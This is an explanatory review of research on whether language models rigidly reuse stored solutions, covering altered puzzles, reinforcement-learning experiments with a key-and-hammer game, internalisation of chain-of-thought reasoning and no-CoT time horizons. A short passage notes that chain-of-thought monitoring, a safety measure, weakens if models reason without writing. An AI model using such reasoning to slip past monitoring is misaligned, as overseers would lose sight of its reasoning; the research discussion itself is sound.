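For one altered problem, the answer key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so a model that correctly answers only 3 is marked wrong. Of the six altered mathematics problems that Jang and colleagues print as examples, two have wrong answers in the key and a third asks for a least value that does not exist. Careful reasoning could therefore lower a model's score. The puzzles are better evidence because their answers are simple.

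The study is also weak evidence about outcome rewards. Jang and colleagues tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that its developers trained further by rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy was 8.5 points lower than the original Qwen model's on the altered AIME problems and 2.5 points higher on the altered MATH-500 problems. Each score has a margin of error of 6 to 8 points, so the two models' ranges overlap on both sets and neither difference is conclusive. Jang and colleagues say they have not identified which part of reinforcement learning causes the rigidity.

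### Famous paradoxes with trivial questions

In a group of only 23 people, the chance that at least two share a birthday is just over half. This is the birthday paradox, and the usual solution multiplies the chances that each new person has a different birthday from everyone before:

$$1-\frac{365\times364\times\cdots\times343}{365^{23}}\approx 0.507$$

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used the wording of the birthday problem to pose a much easier question in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. The prompt describes a room of $n$ people with a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and the model must give the number of rooms, which is one.

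Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often got questions like this wrong. A typical response began by comparing the problem to the birthday paradox and then attempted the complicated solution. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate when the researchers gave them larger reasoning budgets. Longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests.

Adding irrelevant mathematical puzzles to the prompt tended to make all three models more accurate, o3 most of all. This is surprising because such distractors usually lower accuracy. A similar test asked how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has. When the prompt contained five distractors, DeepSeek-R1 was right in 70% of its shortest responses but only 30% of its longest. Gema and colleagues think the extra text helped with the paradoxes by making them harder to recognise.

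That is what we would expect of a habit, which depends on a cue and should stop when the cue is disguised. But a distrustful reader would behave the same way. Only a reader who recognises the birthday paradox has reason to suspect that "rooms" is a slip for "people". An experimenter could separate the two explanations by adding a statement that the wording is intentional, as Jang and colleagues did. If the model still calculated birthdays, distrust would be a much less likely explanation.

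### Instructions about how to reason

Users can also tell a model how to write its reasoning without changing the problem. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that writing a chain of thought can make a model worse at following instructions in general. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) later tested instructions about the chain of thought itself in *ReasonIF*.

Researchers paired each of 300 questions with one of six instructions, such as to reason in a particular language, stay under a word limit, use only capital letters or avoid commas. Six open models followed the instruction in 15.6% of their chains of thought, but followed the same kinds of instruction in 57.3% of their visible responses. None of the models ever reasoned in capitals or in JSON, a structured data format, when told to. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was told to add 10 and 5 using fewer than five words of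 reasoning, but its reasoning began with a much longer sentence about what the user wanted.

Distrust is an unlikely explanation, because the model had clearly read that instruction and a user has no obvious reason to lie about wanting capital letters. Lack of practice is more plausible, since rewarding right answers does not train a model to control the style of its reasoning. Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 238 examples in which the reasoning followed such instructions. Its compliance rose from 11% to 27% overall and from 0% to 35% for capitals, while its accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%.

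DeepSeek-R1 was an exception, following every instruction about which language to reason in. DeepSeek had rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, so language may be the one feature of its reasoning that training had taught it to control. The other models all scored above 27% on language, but 27% of these instructions asked for English, so a model that always reasoned in English would have scored about that much anyway.

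ReasonIF does not test for habit in the sense of outcome devaluation, because a user's request for capitals does not make lower-case reasoning any less useful for solving the problem. The experiment shows that the form of a chain of thought can be hard to control from the prompt. A model that ignores a request for capitals may still respond well when a fact in the problem changes.

### Altered problems in 2026

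All these scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Studies from 2026 use newer models, but some run them with extended reasoning turned off.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles for *The Riddle Riddle* and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, simply because Monday is three days after Friday.

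Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84.9% of the real riddles and only 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred people showed the opposite pattern, solving 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. The models looked for a trick in about half of their answers to riddles that had none. Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted best and usually gave the literal answer.

The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of each real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better the models had memorised a riddle, the more often they solved it and the more often they failed its altered version. This is good evidence of stored conclusions but not much evidence about reasoning strategies, because no model used extended reasoning and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. If the recomputation claim is right, a model should do worst under these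 conditions.

In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight models with and without a chain of thought on 50 textbook probability problems and 20 counterintuitive ones, many of them disguised versions of known paradoxes. Average accuracy was 96% on the textbook problems and 59% on the counterintuitive ones. Reasoning made little difference to the textbook problems but helped considerably with the counterintuitive ones, with Mistral Large 3 as the notable exception. GPT-5.4 Thinking had the best score on the counterintuitive problems, 84%.

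One of their problems reverses the answer to the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a sheep and offers a switch. Switching wins the car two times out of three. In the altered version, the contestant wants a "golden" sheep, which the host cannot tell from the ordinary one. The host opens another door and reveals the ordinary sheep.

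If the contestant has picked the golden sheep, the host has to reveal the ordinary one. If the contestant has picked the car, the host reveals the ordinary sheep only half the time. If the contestant has picked the ordinary sheep, the host cannot reveal it at all. The chance that the golden sheep is behind the contestant's door is therefore

$$\frac{\tfrac13\times 1}{\tfrac13\times 1+\tfrac13\times\tfrac12+\tfrac13\times 0}=\frac23$$

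and the contestant should stay. Several models recommended switching.

Avena and colleagues conclude that language models are not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners, but the comparison between the two conditions is more relevant to caching than the average. On problems designed so that the familiar answer is wrong, models did better when they wrote out their reasoning. The recomputation claim predicts this result, but Jang and colleagues found the opposite in most of their puzzle comparisons. Twenty problems is a small sample, and the problems also differ in kind. The altered rabbit puzzle is trivial if you accept the new fact, but the golden sheep problem requires a calculation few people could do at a glance. Writing out steps may help when the changed problem needs working out and hurt when it only needs to be read literally.

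Reasoning did not clearly protect models from misleading suggestions. Average accuracy fell by 34% when the prompt included another model's wrong solution, and by 11% when it included a wrong answer without an explanation. These errors come from trusting the prompt too much, so training a model to accept every statement in a prompt might fix the rabbit problem but make these errors worse.

Models also face problems whose stated conditions rule out any solution. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports tests on such problems about beams, turbine disks and other parts. In a typical one, the model must find the stresses left in a beam after a load that would have made it collapse. One older model noted the flaw in eight replies, but in five of them it still gave numbers for the impossible state, and in the other three it changed the problem to make it solvable.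 Giving numbers after noting the flaw looks more like a habit of always producing an answer than a failure to understand.

The seven strongest models on another part of the test, however, missed a false premise 43 times, and in 25 of those cases they had not examined it. In those 25 cases the models failed to look for the facts rather than overriding them, perhaps because problems in training nearly always had a solution.

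For *Humanity's First Exam*, the broadest recent test of easy questions, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts in families of four close variants, starting from questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try and solved every family at least once. But their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants. GPT-6.2 Astra did best by this measure, with 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

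These five models could solve every family, so their remaining errors are mostly lapses rather than a lack of ability. The errors also don't look much like misapplied methods. Across the benchmark, 73% of wrong answers were failures of visual perception, such as miscounting the mugs in a picture, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. But the benchmark was not designed to trigger familiar solutions where they don't work, so high scores on it do not show that newer models have stopped making errors like the one with the rabbits.

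### The key and the hammer

In all of these tests, it is hard to say how far a model should trust its experience over the prompt. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a small world where this question has an exact answer.

The agent plays a text game in a room whose exit is blocked by obstacles such as a locked chest. Two tools lie next to each obstacle, for instance a key and a hammer. In most games, the key opens the chest 80% of the time. In a few games, the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. Whenever a tool fails, the game prints only "nothing", so the agent cannot tell bad luck from a changed lock. It earns a reward of 1 if it leaves the room within a limited number of moves.

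Let $\nu$ be the share of games in which the lock has changed. After $k$ failures of the key, the probability that this is one of them is

$$\pi(k)=\frac{\nu}{\nu+(1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

With $\nu=0.05$, this probability is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If the agent has one attempt left, the hammer works with probability $\pi$ and the key with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$. The hammer is better when $\pi$ is above about 44%, so the agent should try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

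Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games. A scripted player had played these games, and it switched tools after $k$ failures with probability $\pi(k)$. The models learned to do the same almost exactly. The researchers then trained them further with GRPO and a reward for leaving the room. They measured how the models divided their choices between the two tools:

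| Share of games with a changed lock | Failures so far | Probability that the lock has changed | Chose the hammer before GRPO | Chose the hammer after GRPO | Better tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

Training moved the models towards the better tool in every case, even though the key had worked in most rewarded games, which might have increased their reliance on it. On new problems, training closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible play.

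This is clear evidence against the idea that outcome rewards always make a familiar response rigid. The trained policy is stored, and these models write no reasoning, but the policy still responds to the number of failures and to how reliable each tool usually is. In the terms used for the rats, the key is a good default that the agent usually gives up once it has enough evidence that the key no longer works.

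The result depends on the original model already switching often enough. The researchers varied this by mixing in games by another scripted player, who kept trying the key until it had failed four times, which was too late to matter. When the training games showed a switch in 1 of 23 decisions made after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When the rate was 1 in 232 or lower, none of 90 runs learned it. GRPO even cut the model's small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. The rewards kept strengthening the choice of the key, which usually worked, and the model almost never won by trying the hammer at the right moment.

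The researchers tested switching on nine obstacles in the game, each with its own usual tool. Of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch on all nine, 138 on none, and only 19 on some. The successful runs had learned a general rule to try the other tool after the usual one failed repeatedly. In one run, the model never tried the other tool on one of the obstacles during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Training had stored a procedure that carried over to an obstacle where switching had never earned a reward.

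Whether a run learned the rule was partly a matter of luck, but the researchers could predict the odds beforehand. GRPO learns to switch from a group of attempts only if at least one attempt switches and wins. If $q_i$ is the chance that a single attempt in group $i$ does so, and $N$ is the number of attempts per group, then the expected number of successful groups is

$$D=\sum_i\left[1-(1-q_i)^N\right]$$

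With 10 expected successful groups, about one in ten runs learned to switch. With about 35, half did, and with 80, about nine in ten did.

After the first success in a group, further successes add little, so many small groups are better than a few large ones. Suppose that 5% of locks have changed and that a single attempt at a changed lock has a 2% chance of switching in time and winning. Dividing a run of 102,400 attempts into groups of four gives 25,600 groups, 1,280 of them with a changed lock. Each of these 1,280 has a 7.8% chance of containing a success, so about 99 are expected to contain one. With groups of 256, only 20 groups have a changed lock, so at most 20 can contain a success. In the experiment, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of four and 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

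More training fixed some of the failed cases. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in only 1 of 232 decisions. With groups of 256, showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of successful runs from 1 of 10 to all 10. The models that never learned to switch had therefore failed because they saw too few successes, not because they were fundamentally unable to learn it.

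*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training language models in practice, describes the extreme case, in which the first task was so hard that every attempt failed and the model learned nothing in 156 steps. The developers now choose tasks on which the model already succeeds some of the time.

The same mechanism could explain why reasoning models mishandle altered puzzles. If a training set contains many famous problems and hardly any with a fact changed, the model will often be rewarded for giving the known solution and seldom for reading a changed fact literally. It could then become more rigid on altered problems as it gets better at ordinary ones. Developers might prevent this by including enough altered problems that the model sometimes gets right. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did not test this, and nobody knows whether the number 35 applies outside their game. Changing the learning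 rate or the optimiser alone could double or triple it.

The researchers took a first look at a full-sized model, OLMo-3-7B, by describing the same situations to it in ordinary English. After one failure of the usual tool, the final version of the model switched 95% of the time where its prior expectations about the tool were weak and 74% where they were strong. Training after pretraining had made it more likely to switch. But the model could not yet play whole games reliably enough for the researchers to train it on them. They also cite a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues in which language models played a puzzle game with altered physical rules and kept acting on the familiar rules.

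## Training explicit reasoning into a single pass

The models in the key-and-hammer game learned to imitate a player that calculated its odds, without writing out any calculation themselves. Developers can do something similar with a model's own reasoning. They first train the model to solve problems by writing out the steps, then train it to give the answers directly. This process, called internalisation, turns reasoning the model once wrote out into a stored response.

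### Search as a teacher

The idea is older than language models. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, count Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 as an early example. The program gave each position $s$ a quick score $h_\theta(s)$, a weighted sum of features of the board. It could get a better score by looking ahead, for instance by one move of its own, $a$, and one reply, $b$:

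$$P(h_\theta)(s)=\max_a\min_b\,h_\theta(s_{ab})$$

Samuel's method then adjusted the weights to bring the quick score closer to the search result. If the quick score matched that result perfectly, the next two-move search would be equivalent to a four-move search with the old score, because the new score at the end of each line would already reflect a search two moves further ahead.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) used the same principle with a neural network. For each position, the network assigns probabilities to the possible moves, favouring those that look strong, and predicts who will win. A tree search then optimises directly, using these estimates to explore possible continuations and find better move probabilities. Training amortises the search by moving the network's probabilities towards the improved ones, and it also moves the network's prediction of the winner towards the actual result of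 the game. The improved network makes the next round of search stronger. In the same year, Anthony, Tian and Barber called this method expert iteration, with the slow search as the expert and the network as its apprentice. AlphaZero later extended the approach to chess and shogi.

Tsilivis and colleagues give a definition that covers both games and chains of thought. Let $h_\theta$ be a network and $P$ a slower procedure that calls it many times, such as writing out a chain of thought one token at a time. New parameters $\theta'$ internalise the procedure if the new network is faster and

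$$h_{\theta'}(x)=P(h_\theta)(x)\quad\text{for every input }x$$

They also define a looser version, in which the fast network's average error on a particular collection of problems $D$ must be within some small $\varepsilon$ of the slow procedure's. Storing the result loses nothing under the strict definition, however the problem changes, but a network that meets only the looser one can do as well as the slow procedure on $D$ and fail everywhere else. Training on examples normally aims only at the looser version.

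### Removing the steps one at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, start with a model that writes out long multiplication. For 12 × 34, the steps are 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which add up to 408. The model writes every number with the units digit first, so 48 becomes "8 4" and 360 becomes "0 6 3". The researchers then delete tokens from the start of the steps and keep training:

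| Stage | Steps the model writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | (none) | 8 0 4 |

At stage 1, the model no longer writes the first 8 but still needs it for the units digit of the answer, so it has to work it out internally. If $x$ is the question, $z_1,\dots,z_m$ are the steps, $y$ is the answer and $s$ is the number of tokens removed so far, training minimises

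$$-\log P_\theta(y,\,z_{s+1},\dots,z_m\mid x)$$

Each deletion changed the task abruptly and made training unstable. Deng and colleagues therefore reset the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, after each deletion. They also removed extra tokens about 2% of the time to give the model early practice at the next stage. For seven-digit numbers, they removed eight tokens per pass through the training data. Removing sixteen, or deleting from the end of the steps, worked less well.

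With this method, GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. Skipping the 246 tokens of working made it 11 times faster, though it still wrote the answer one digit at a time. The same model trained only on answers got 29% of four-digit problems right and none of the nine-digit ones. The earlier *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) used a second network to imitate the internal activity of a teacher that wrote out its steps. That method reached 97% accuracy with four-digit numbers but only 10% with five-digit ones.

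The reasoning steps for word problems were harder to internalise. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, Mistral 7B scored 68% with written steps, 51% after internalising them and 38% when trained only on answers. The smaller Phi-3 scored 74%, 31% and 28%, so it kept very little of the benefit of written steps after internalising them.

*Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024) takes a more direct approach, training a model on the final answers it reached by reasoning at length. The title uses psychologists' terms for deliberate (System 2) and automatic (System 1) thinking. Tsilivis and colleagues describe the method's results on more sophisticated problems as mixed.

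### Why gradual removal helps

Multiplication is one of several tasks that networks struggle to learn from answers alone. Another is the hidden parity problem, about which Tsilivis and colleagues prove a result. The input is a string of bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of secret positions contain a 1. For example, if the secret positions are 1, 3 and 4 and the input is 1 0 1 1 0, all three secret positions contain a 1. Three is odd, so the answer is 1.

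This is hard to learn from examples because a nearly correct guess at the positions predicts the answer no better than a random one. A learner that has found positions 1 and 3 but not 4 will be right half the time. With 12 secret positions among 25, there are 5,200,300 possible sets. Written steps make the problem much easier because they show the parity so far. In the example, it is 1 after position 1, 0 after position 3 and 1 after position 4. Each step depends only on the previous step and one new bit, so the learner can find the positions one by one.

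Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, can learn the written steps and then internalise them. Each time training removes a step, the network has to add one position to those it has already found. By the end, it gives the right parity for every input in a single pass, and the total training time grows only polynomially with the number of bits. Researchers believe that no method can efficiently learn the same function from noisy answers alone.

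Skipping several steps at once is much harder, according to Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Of Thought Compression*. They measure the difficulty of a step by its order $r$, the number of inputs that a learner must consider together before any of them is informative. In their simplified transformer, the useful part of the training signal shrinks as $m^{-r}$, where $m$ is the length of the context. The number of examples needed therefore grows at least as fast as

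$$m^{2(r-1)}\log m$$

Written steps can combine two values at a time, which keeps $r$ at 2. Combining four values without writing the intermediate results raises $r$ to 4. With a context of 20 tokens, this increases the number of examples required from 400 to 64 million, ignoring the logarithm and constants.

The theory also explains why skipping steps is sometimes easy. A model can learn directly that the Louvre is in Europe, without going through Paris and France, because the two words are associated. Arithmetic usually has no such association. Li and colleagues addressed this by training internal stand-ins for the missing steps to match the steps themselves. On logic problems they designed to rule out shortcuts, this method was 54.4 times faster than written reasoning and about as accurate. Gradual removal also avoids the difficulty, because the network never has to find more than one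 new position at a time.

### The cost on unfamiliar inputs

The parity network works on every input, but the networks that Tsilivis and colleagues trained often did not. Their main task was a counter that returns to 0 when it reaches some number $n$. With $n=3$, a counter at 2 that receives a 2 moves to 1. The model receives 15 to 25 inputs and must output the counter's final position. The researchers ran each set-up 30 times and counted a run as successful if the model was right more than 95% of the time.

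Models that wrote down every intermediate position succeeded, even on test sequences whose inputs had unusually high or low totals, while models trained only on final positions failed. After internalisation, many models still did perfectly on ordinary sequences, but far fewer passed the unusual ones. In two runs the researchers followed in detail, accuracy on unusual sequences fell as they removed more of the written steps.

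They suspect that the network has replaced many small additions with one large one. A model that writes its steps only ever adds two numbers between 0 and 2, and all nine combinations come up constantly in training. A model that adds 25 inputs at once has to learn the right remainder for every total from 0 to 50. If the inputs are random, about 96% of the totals in training lie between 17 and 33, so the model has very few examples of totals such as 5 or 45. The parity network did not have this weakness because its designers built in the rule for odd and even totals, whereas the counter networks had to learn their rules.

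A stored procedure can therefore be reliable when written out but lose that reliability when training compresses it. The test also changed only modestly, with the same rule and a different mix of inputs.

### What happens to the steps inside the network

In the counter experiments, wider networks internalised the task more often than deeper ones when the total number of parameters was held roughly constant. Even a single-layer network could succeed at 25 steps or fewer, though it has no room to carry out the steps in sequence. These results suggest that an internalised chain of thought does not run through the layers of the network at one step per layer.

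Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined a two-layer network that had internalised four-digit multiplication by Deng and colleagues' method. It was right every time, while the same network trained only on answers was right less than 1% of the time. Finding the hundreds digit of 1234 × 5678, for example, requires the products 2 × 8, 3 × 7 and 4 × 6. They total 61, and a carry of 5 from the tens makes 66, so the digit is 6. In the internalised network, the first layer picks out pairs of digits and stores information about their products at various positions in the text. The second layer retrieves the information needed for each digit of the answer. The researchers could also estimate the running total, 66 in this example, from the network's activity.

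This network still calculates its answer from the digits in its input. However, training has stored a new procedure that suits the network's parallel structure, rather than an internal copy of the written method, which multiplied a whole number by one digit at a time.

The network trained only on answers had the same structure but never found this procedure. It learned the first and last digits but not the middle ones. When Bai and colleagues added a training signal that rewarded the network for representing the running total, it reached perfect accuracy without seeing any written steps. The written steps had guided training, and the finished network did not need them.

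Other networks do learn shortcuts. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 to answer short chains of arithmetic directly, such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b. When the lines always came in the order of calculation, the model worked through them internally. It correctly answered all chains of up to five steps, the longest in its training, and nearly 90% of seven-step chains. The researchers changed the model's internal activity at different points and showed that it stored each intermediate result and used it in the next step.

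When the training data had the lines in random order, accuracy on five-step chains was about 40%. The model had learned to combine the numbers using the plus and minus signs in their lines. This works for the chain above, since 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. It fails if the second line is b = 10 − a, because subtracting a variable reverses the sign of every number that went into it. The model's method gives 6 + 2 − 10 + 4 = 2, but the right answer is 6. On five-step chains in the order of calculation, accuracy was 92% when no line subtracted a variable, 20% when one did and 4% when two did. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems without written reasoning fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two lines subtracted a variable.

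Lin and colleagues trained on answers from the start, so their experiment shows the effects of direct training, not of internalising an existing procedure. But it is a clear case of a model continuing to apply a cached method where it no longer works, even though the prompt contains every fact the model needs. Whether the same kind of network learned a sound procedure or a shortcut depended on the regularities in its training data. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) cites similar findings that models often learn to combine chains of facts internally only if training includes many examples of such combinations.

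The evidence from Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, is harder to interpret. They trained a small Llama model on questions about cause and effect. The questions came in pairs with similar wording and opposite answers, such as whether umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon and whether the monsoon causes both. They used one question from each pair for training and the other for testing. Depending on the type of question, the model got 69% to 89% right after learning to write out the causal reasoning, 76% to 90% after training meant to make it internalise the reasoning, and 52% to 66% after training only on answers.

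Wang and colleagues compared the three models' internal activity at the end of the question, before the models had written anything. The internalising model's similarity was 0.73 to 0.89 to the model that wrote out its reasoning and 0.09 to 0.14 to the answer-only model, on a scale where 1 means that two patterns point in the same direction. The researchers take this as evidence that the model had internalised the reasoning.

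But their method removed the steps only from the training score and left them in the text the model learned from. In the test, the model still wrote reasoning before its answer. Two models about to write an explanation may well have similar activity, and a model about to write "Yes" or "No" may well differ from both. The measurements are therefore weak evidence that the network carried out the steps internally.

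### What frontier models solve without writing

Researchers have also measured how much large commercial models can do without a chain of thought, regardless of how they acquired the ability. In *Think Fast* (2026), Gould, Ward and colleagues tested a range of models on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. They express the results as a time horizon, which is how long people typically take on tasks that a model gets right half the time.

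The horizon without written reasoning had been doubling about once a year. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares this with an earlier estimate that the horizon doubled every 182 days on software tasks when models could write out their reasoning. The two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then had come from written reasoning. The researchers' median forecast was that the horizon without it could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected it to reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. With a yearly doubling, these forecasts imply a horizon of two or three minutes in mid-2026.

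GPT-6 Astra reached the later figure much sooner. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) puts its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because many of the tests had become too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks in this follow-up, compared with four for GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

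Some of these answers may come from memory, since the benchmarks include factual questions. But Astra's gains were large on puzzles and on chains of look-ups, where each result determines what to look up next, and a larger store of facts would not explain those gains very well. The ability is also uneven. A reader of the earlier study, commenting on *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, noted that GPT-5.5 made mistakes when asked to count down and replace every multiple of 7 with another word, a task most people would find easy.

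Astra's design may explain its jump. Press reports before its release described it as a looped transformer, which passes its internal activity through the same layers several times and can therefore do more steps per token. According to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the longest chain of computation in current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka also doubts that looping explains Astra's shorter chains of thought. He thinks a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and so needs to write out less reasoning.

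None of this shows how much of the ability comes from internalising written reasoning. A larger network, a better design or pretraining on more data could also have produced it.

### Reasoning from stored results

Internalisation can repeat. A model reasons in writing, training stores the result, and the model then uses it as a single step in reasoning about something harder. Even working out 12 × 34 in writing depends on this, since the model writes 12 × 4 = 48 without any working, much as a child learning long multiplication relies on the times tables.

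*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), by the data-curation company DatologyAI, describes such a cycle for language models as a commercial strategy. Developers find the patterns that a deployed model repeatedly uses tokens to work through, and add concise answers to the next model's training data. The company trained models that answer questions about images in about 30 tokens on average. Its largest model, with 4 billion parameters, was right 69.1% of the time, compared with 70.4% for Qwen3.5-4B, a reasoning model of the same size that used 1,284 tokens. Each model answered some questions that the other missed, so training on short answers had not simply reproduced the results of long reasoning.

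The cycle saves computation and lets a model spend its written steps on the parts of a problem it has not yet mastered. It resembles the row of ten states, where thinking disappeared as policy iteration converged, except that here harder problems keep arriving. However, errors in stored steps compound. If an argument uses 20 stored results and each is right 99% of the time, all of them will be right in 82% of cases. If an unfamiliar setting lowers each result's accuracy to 90%, that falls to 12%. The written text may not show which step failed.

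AlphaGo Zero has some protection against this, because it still searches when it plays, and the search follows the actual rules of Go. A language model that answers directly has no second procedure to correct it. Suppose the prompt says that all numbers are in base 8, where 12 × 34 is 430. A model that writes its steps can apply the new rule at each one, giving 50 and 360, and then add them. A model that has learned to multiply without writing steps has base-10 carrying in its weights and no written step where it could apply the new rule. Writing the steps doesn't guarantee a correct answer, though. The distilled DeepSeek model wrote out its base-7 sum and still gave the base-10 answer.

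People also lose a record of how the model reached its answer. Gould and colleagues point out that many safety efforts rely on monitoring chains of thought, and that this monitoring is much less useful if a model can do complex reasoning without one.

A model can learn a stored answer and still keep its written reasoning. Tsilivis and colleagues trained some of their counter networks on a mixture of examples with all, some or none of the steps, each with a hint about how long the response should be. The same network could then answer at once or write out every step, and writing out the steps recovered much of its accuracy on unusual sequences. Networks trained by gradually removing the steps did not recover, so they had lost the procedure that the stored answer came from.

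## Does recomputation only move caching up a level?

A model that writes out its steps can apply an unfamiliar rule at each one, but it still needs some way of choosing the steps. If training has stored that way of choosing, fresh reasoning has only moved the cache from answers to methods. A regress argument suggests that something like this is true of every reasoner, people included:

1. Working out what to do means following some procedure, such as comparing routes on a map.
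2. Either the reasoner chose that procedure by further reasoning, or it did not.
3. If it did, the further reasoning also followed a procedure, and the same question arises about that one.
4. Each round of reasoning takes time, and a finite reasoner has time for only so many rounds.

Every piece of reasoning therefore starts with a procedure that the reasoner did not choose by reasoning on that occasion. A language model starts by choosing its first token, which depends only on the prompt and the stored parameters.

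The argument shows only that a reasoner starts planning with a procedure that they did not choose during that planning. The procedure may still be a good one, and the reasoner may have examined it before. A driver planning a trip today, for example, may have compared three ways of planning trips last year and settled on the best.

### The tortoise and the habit of inference

Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) applies the regress to logic. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a simple argument about a triangle:

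- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but asks why that obliges him to accept Z. Achilles agrees to add the step as a premise, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C too, and asks why A, B and C together oblige him to accept Z. Achilles then needs a premise D, and so on without end.

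Each new premise states that the inference is good, but stating this is not the same as drawing the inference. Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* quotes the philosopher Peter Winch's lesson from the story, that learning to infer means learning to do something. Similarly, a reasoning model can write down that carrying works differently in base 7, but it also has to carry differently, and another written reminder would only be one more premise to apply.

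Achilles needs a habit of mind, which the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had already described in 1877. Peirce held that such a habit, inborn or acquired, leads a person from given premises to one conclusion rather than another. The habit is good if it generally leads from true premises to true conclusions.

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress in 1949 against the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then following it. People can consult rules well or badly. If consulting one well required consulting another, nobody could ever begin. But Ryle, unlike Peirce, contrasted habit with intelligence. For him, each performance of a mere habit copies the last one, whereas a person exercising a skill adjusts each performance based on earlier ones.

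Peirce's habits are therefore different from those in the rat experiments. Long division is a habit of inference in his sense, and a person can stop doing it as soon as nobody needs the quotient. The regress shows that every reasoner has habits of Peirce's kind, but not that any of them would persist after outcome devaluation, which the strong reading of the thesis requires.

### The cost of deciding how to decide

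Economists encountered the regress when they tried to include the cost of thinking in their theories. Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) begins with a puzzle from the statistician Leonard Savage about a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Under standard decision theory, the person should act on everything that follows from what they know, which means calculating the digit even if this costs more than the prize is worth.

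The obvious repair is to subtract the effort of thinking from a plan's value, but as *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) points out, every level the agent adds to account for effort creates more effort to account for. If $U(x)$ is the value of a plan $x$ and $C(x)$ is the effort of evaluating it, the agent should look for the plan with the highest $U'(x)=U(x)-C(x)$. But evaluating $U'$ also takes effort, $C'$, so the agent should instead maximise $U''(x)=U'(x)-C'(x)$, and the same applies to $U''$.

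Lipman's example is a choice between two options. Option 0 pays $100. Option 1 pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The agent can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime. If the agent considers both cases equally likely, each option is worth $100 on average. Testing the number first raises the average to $150, because the agent can take $100 when the number is prime and $200 when it is not. The test is therefore worth up to $50 of effort.

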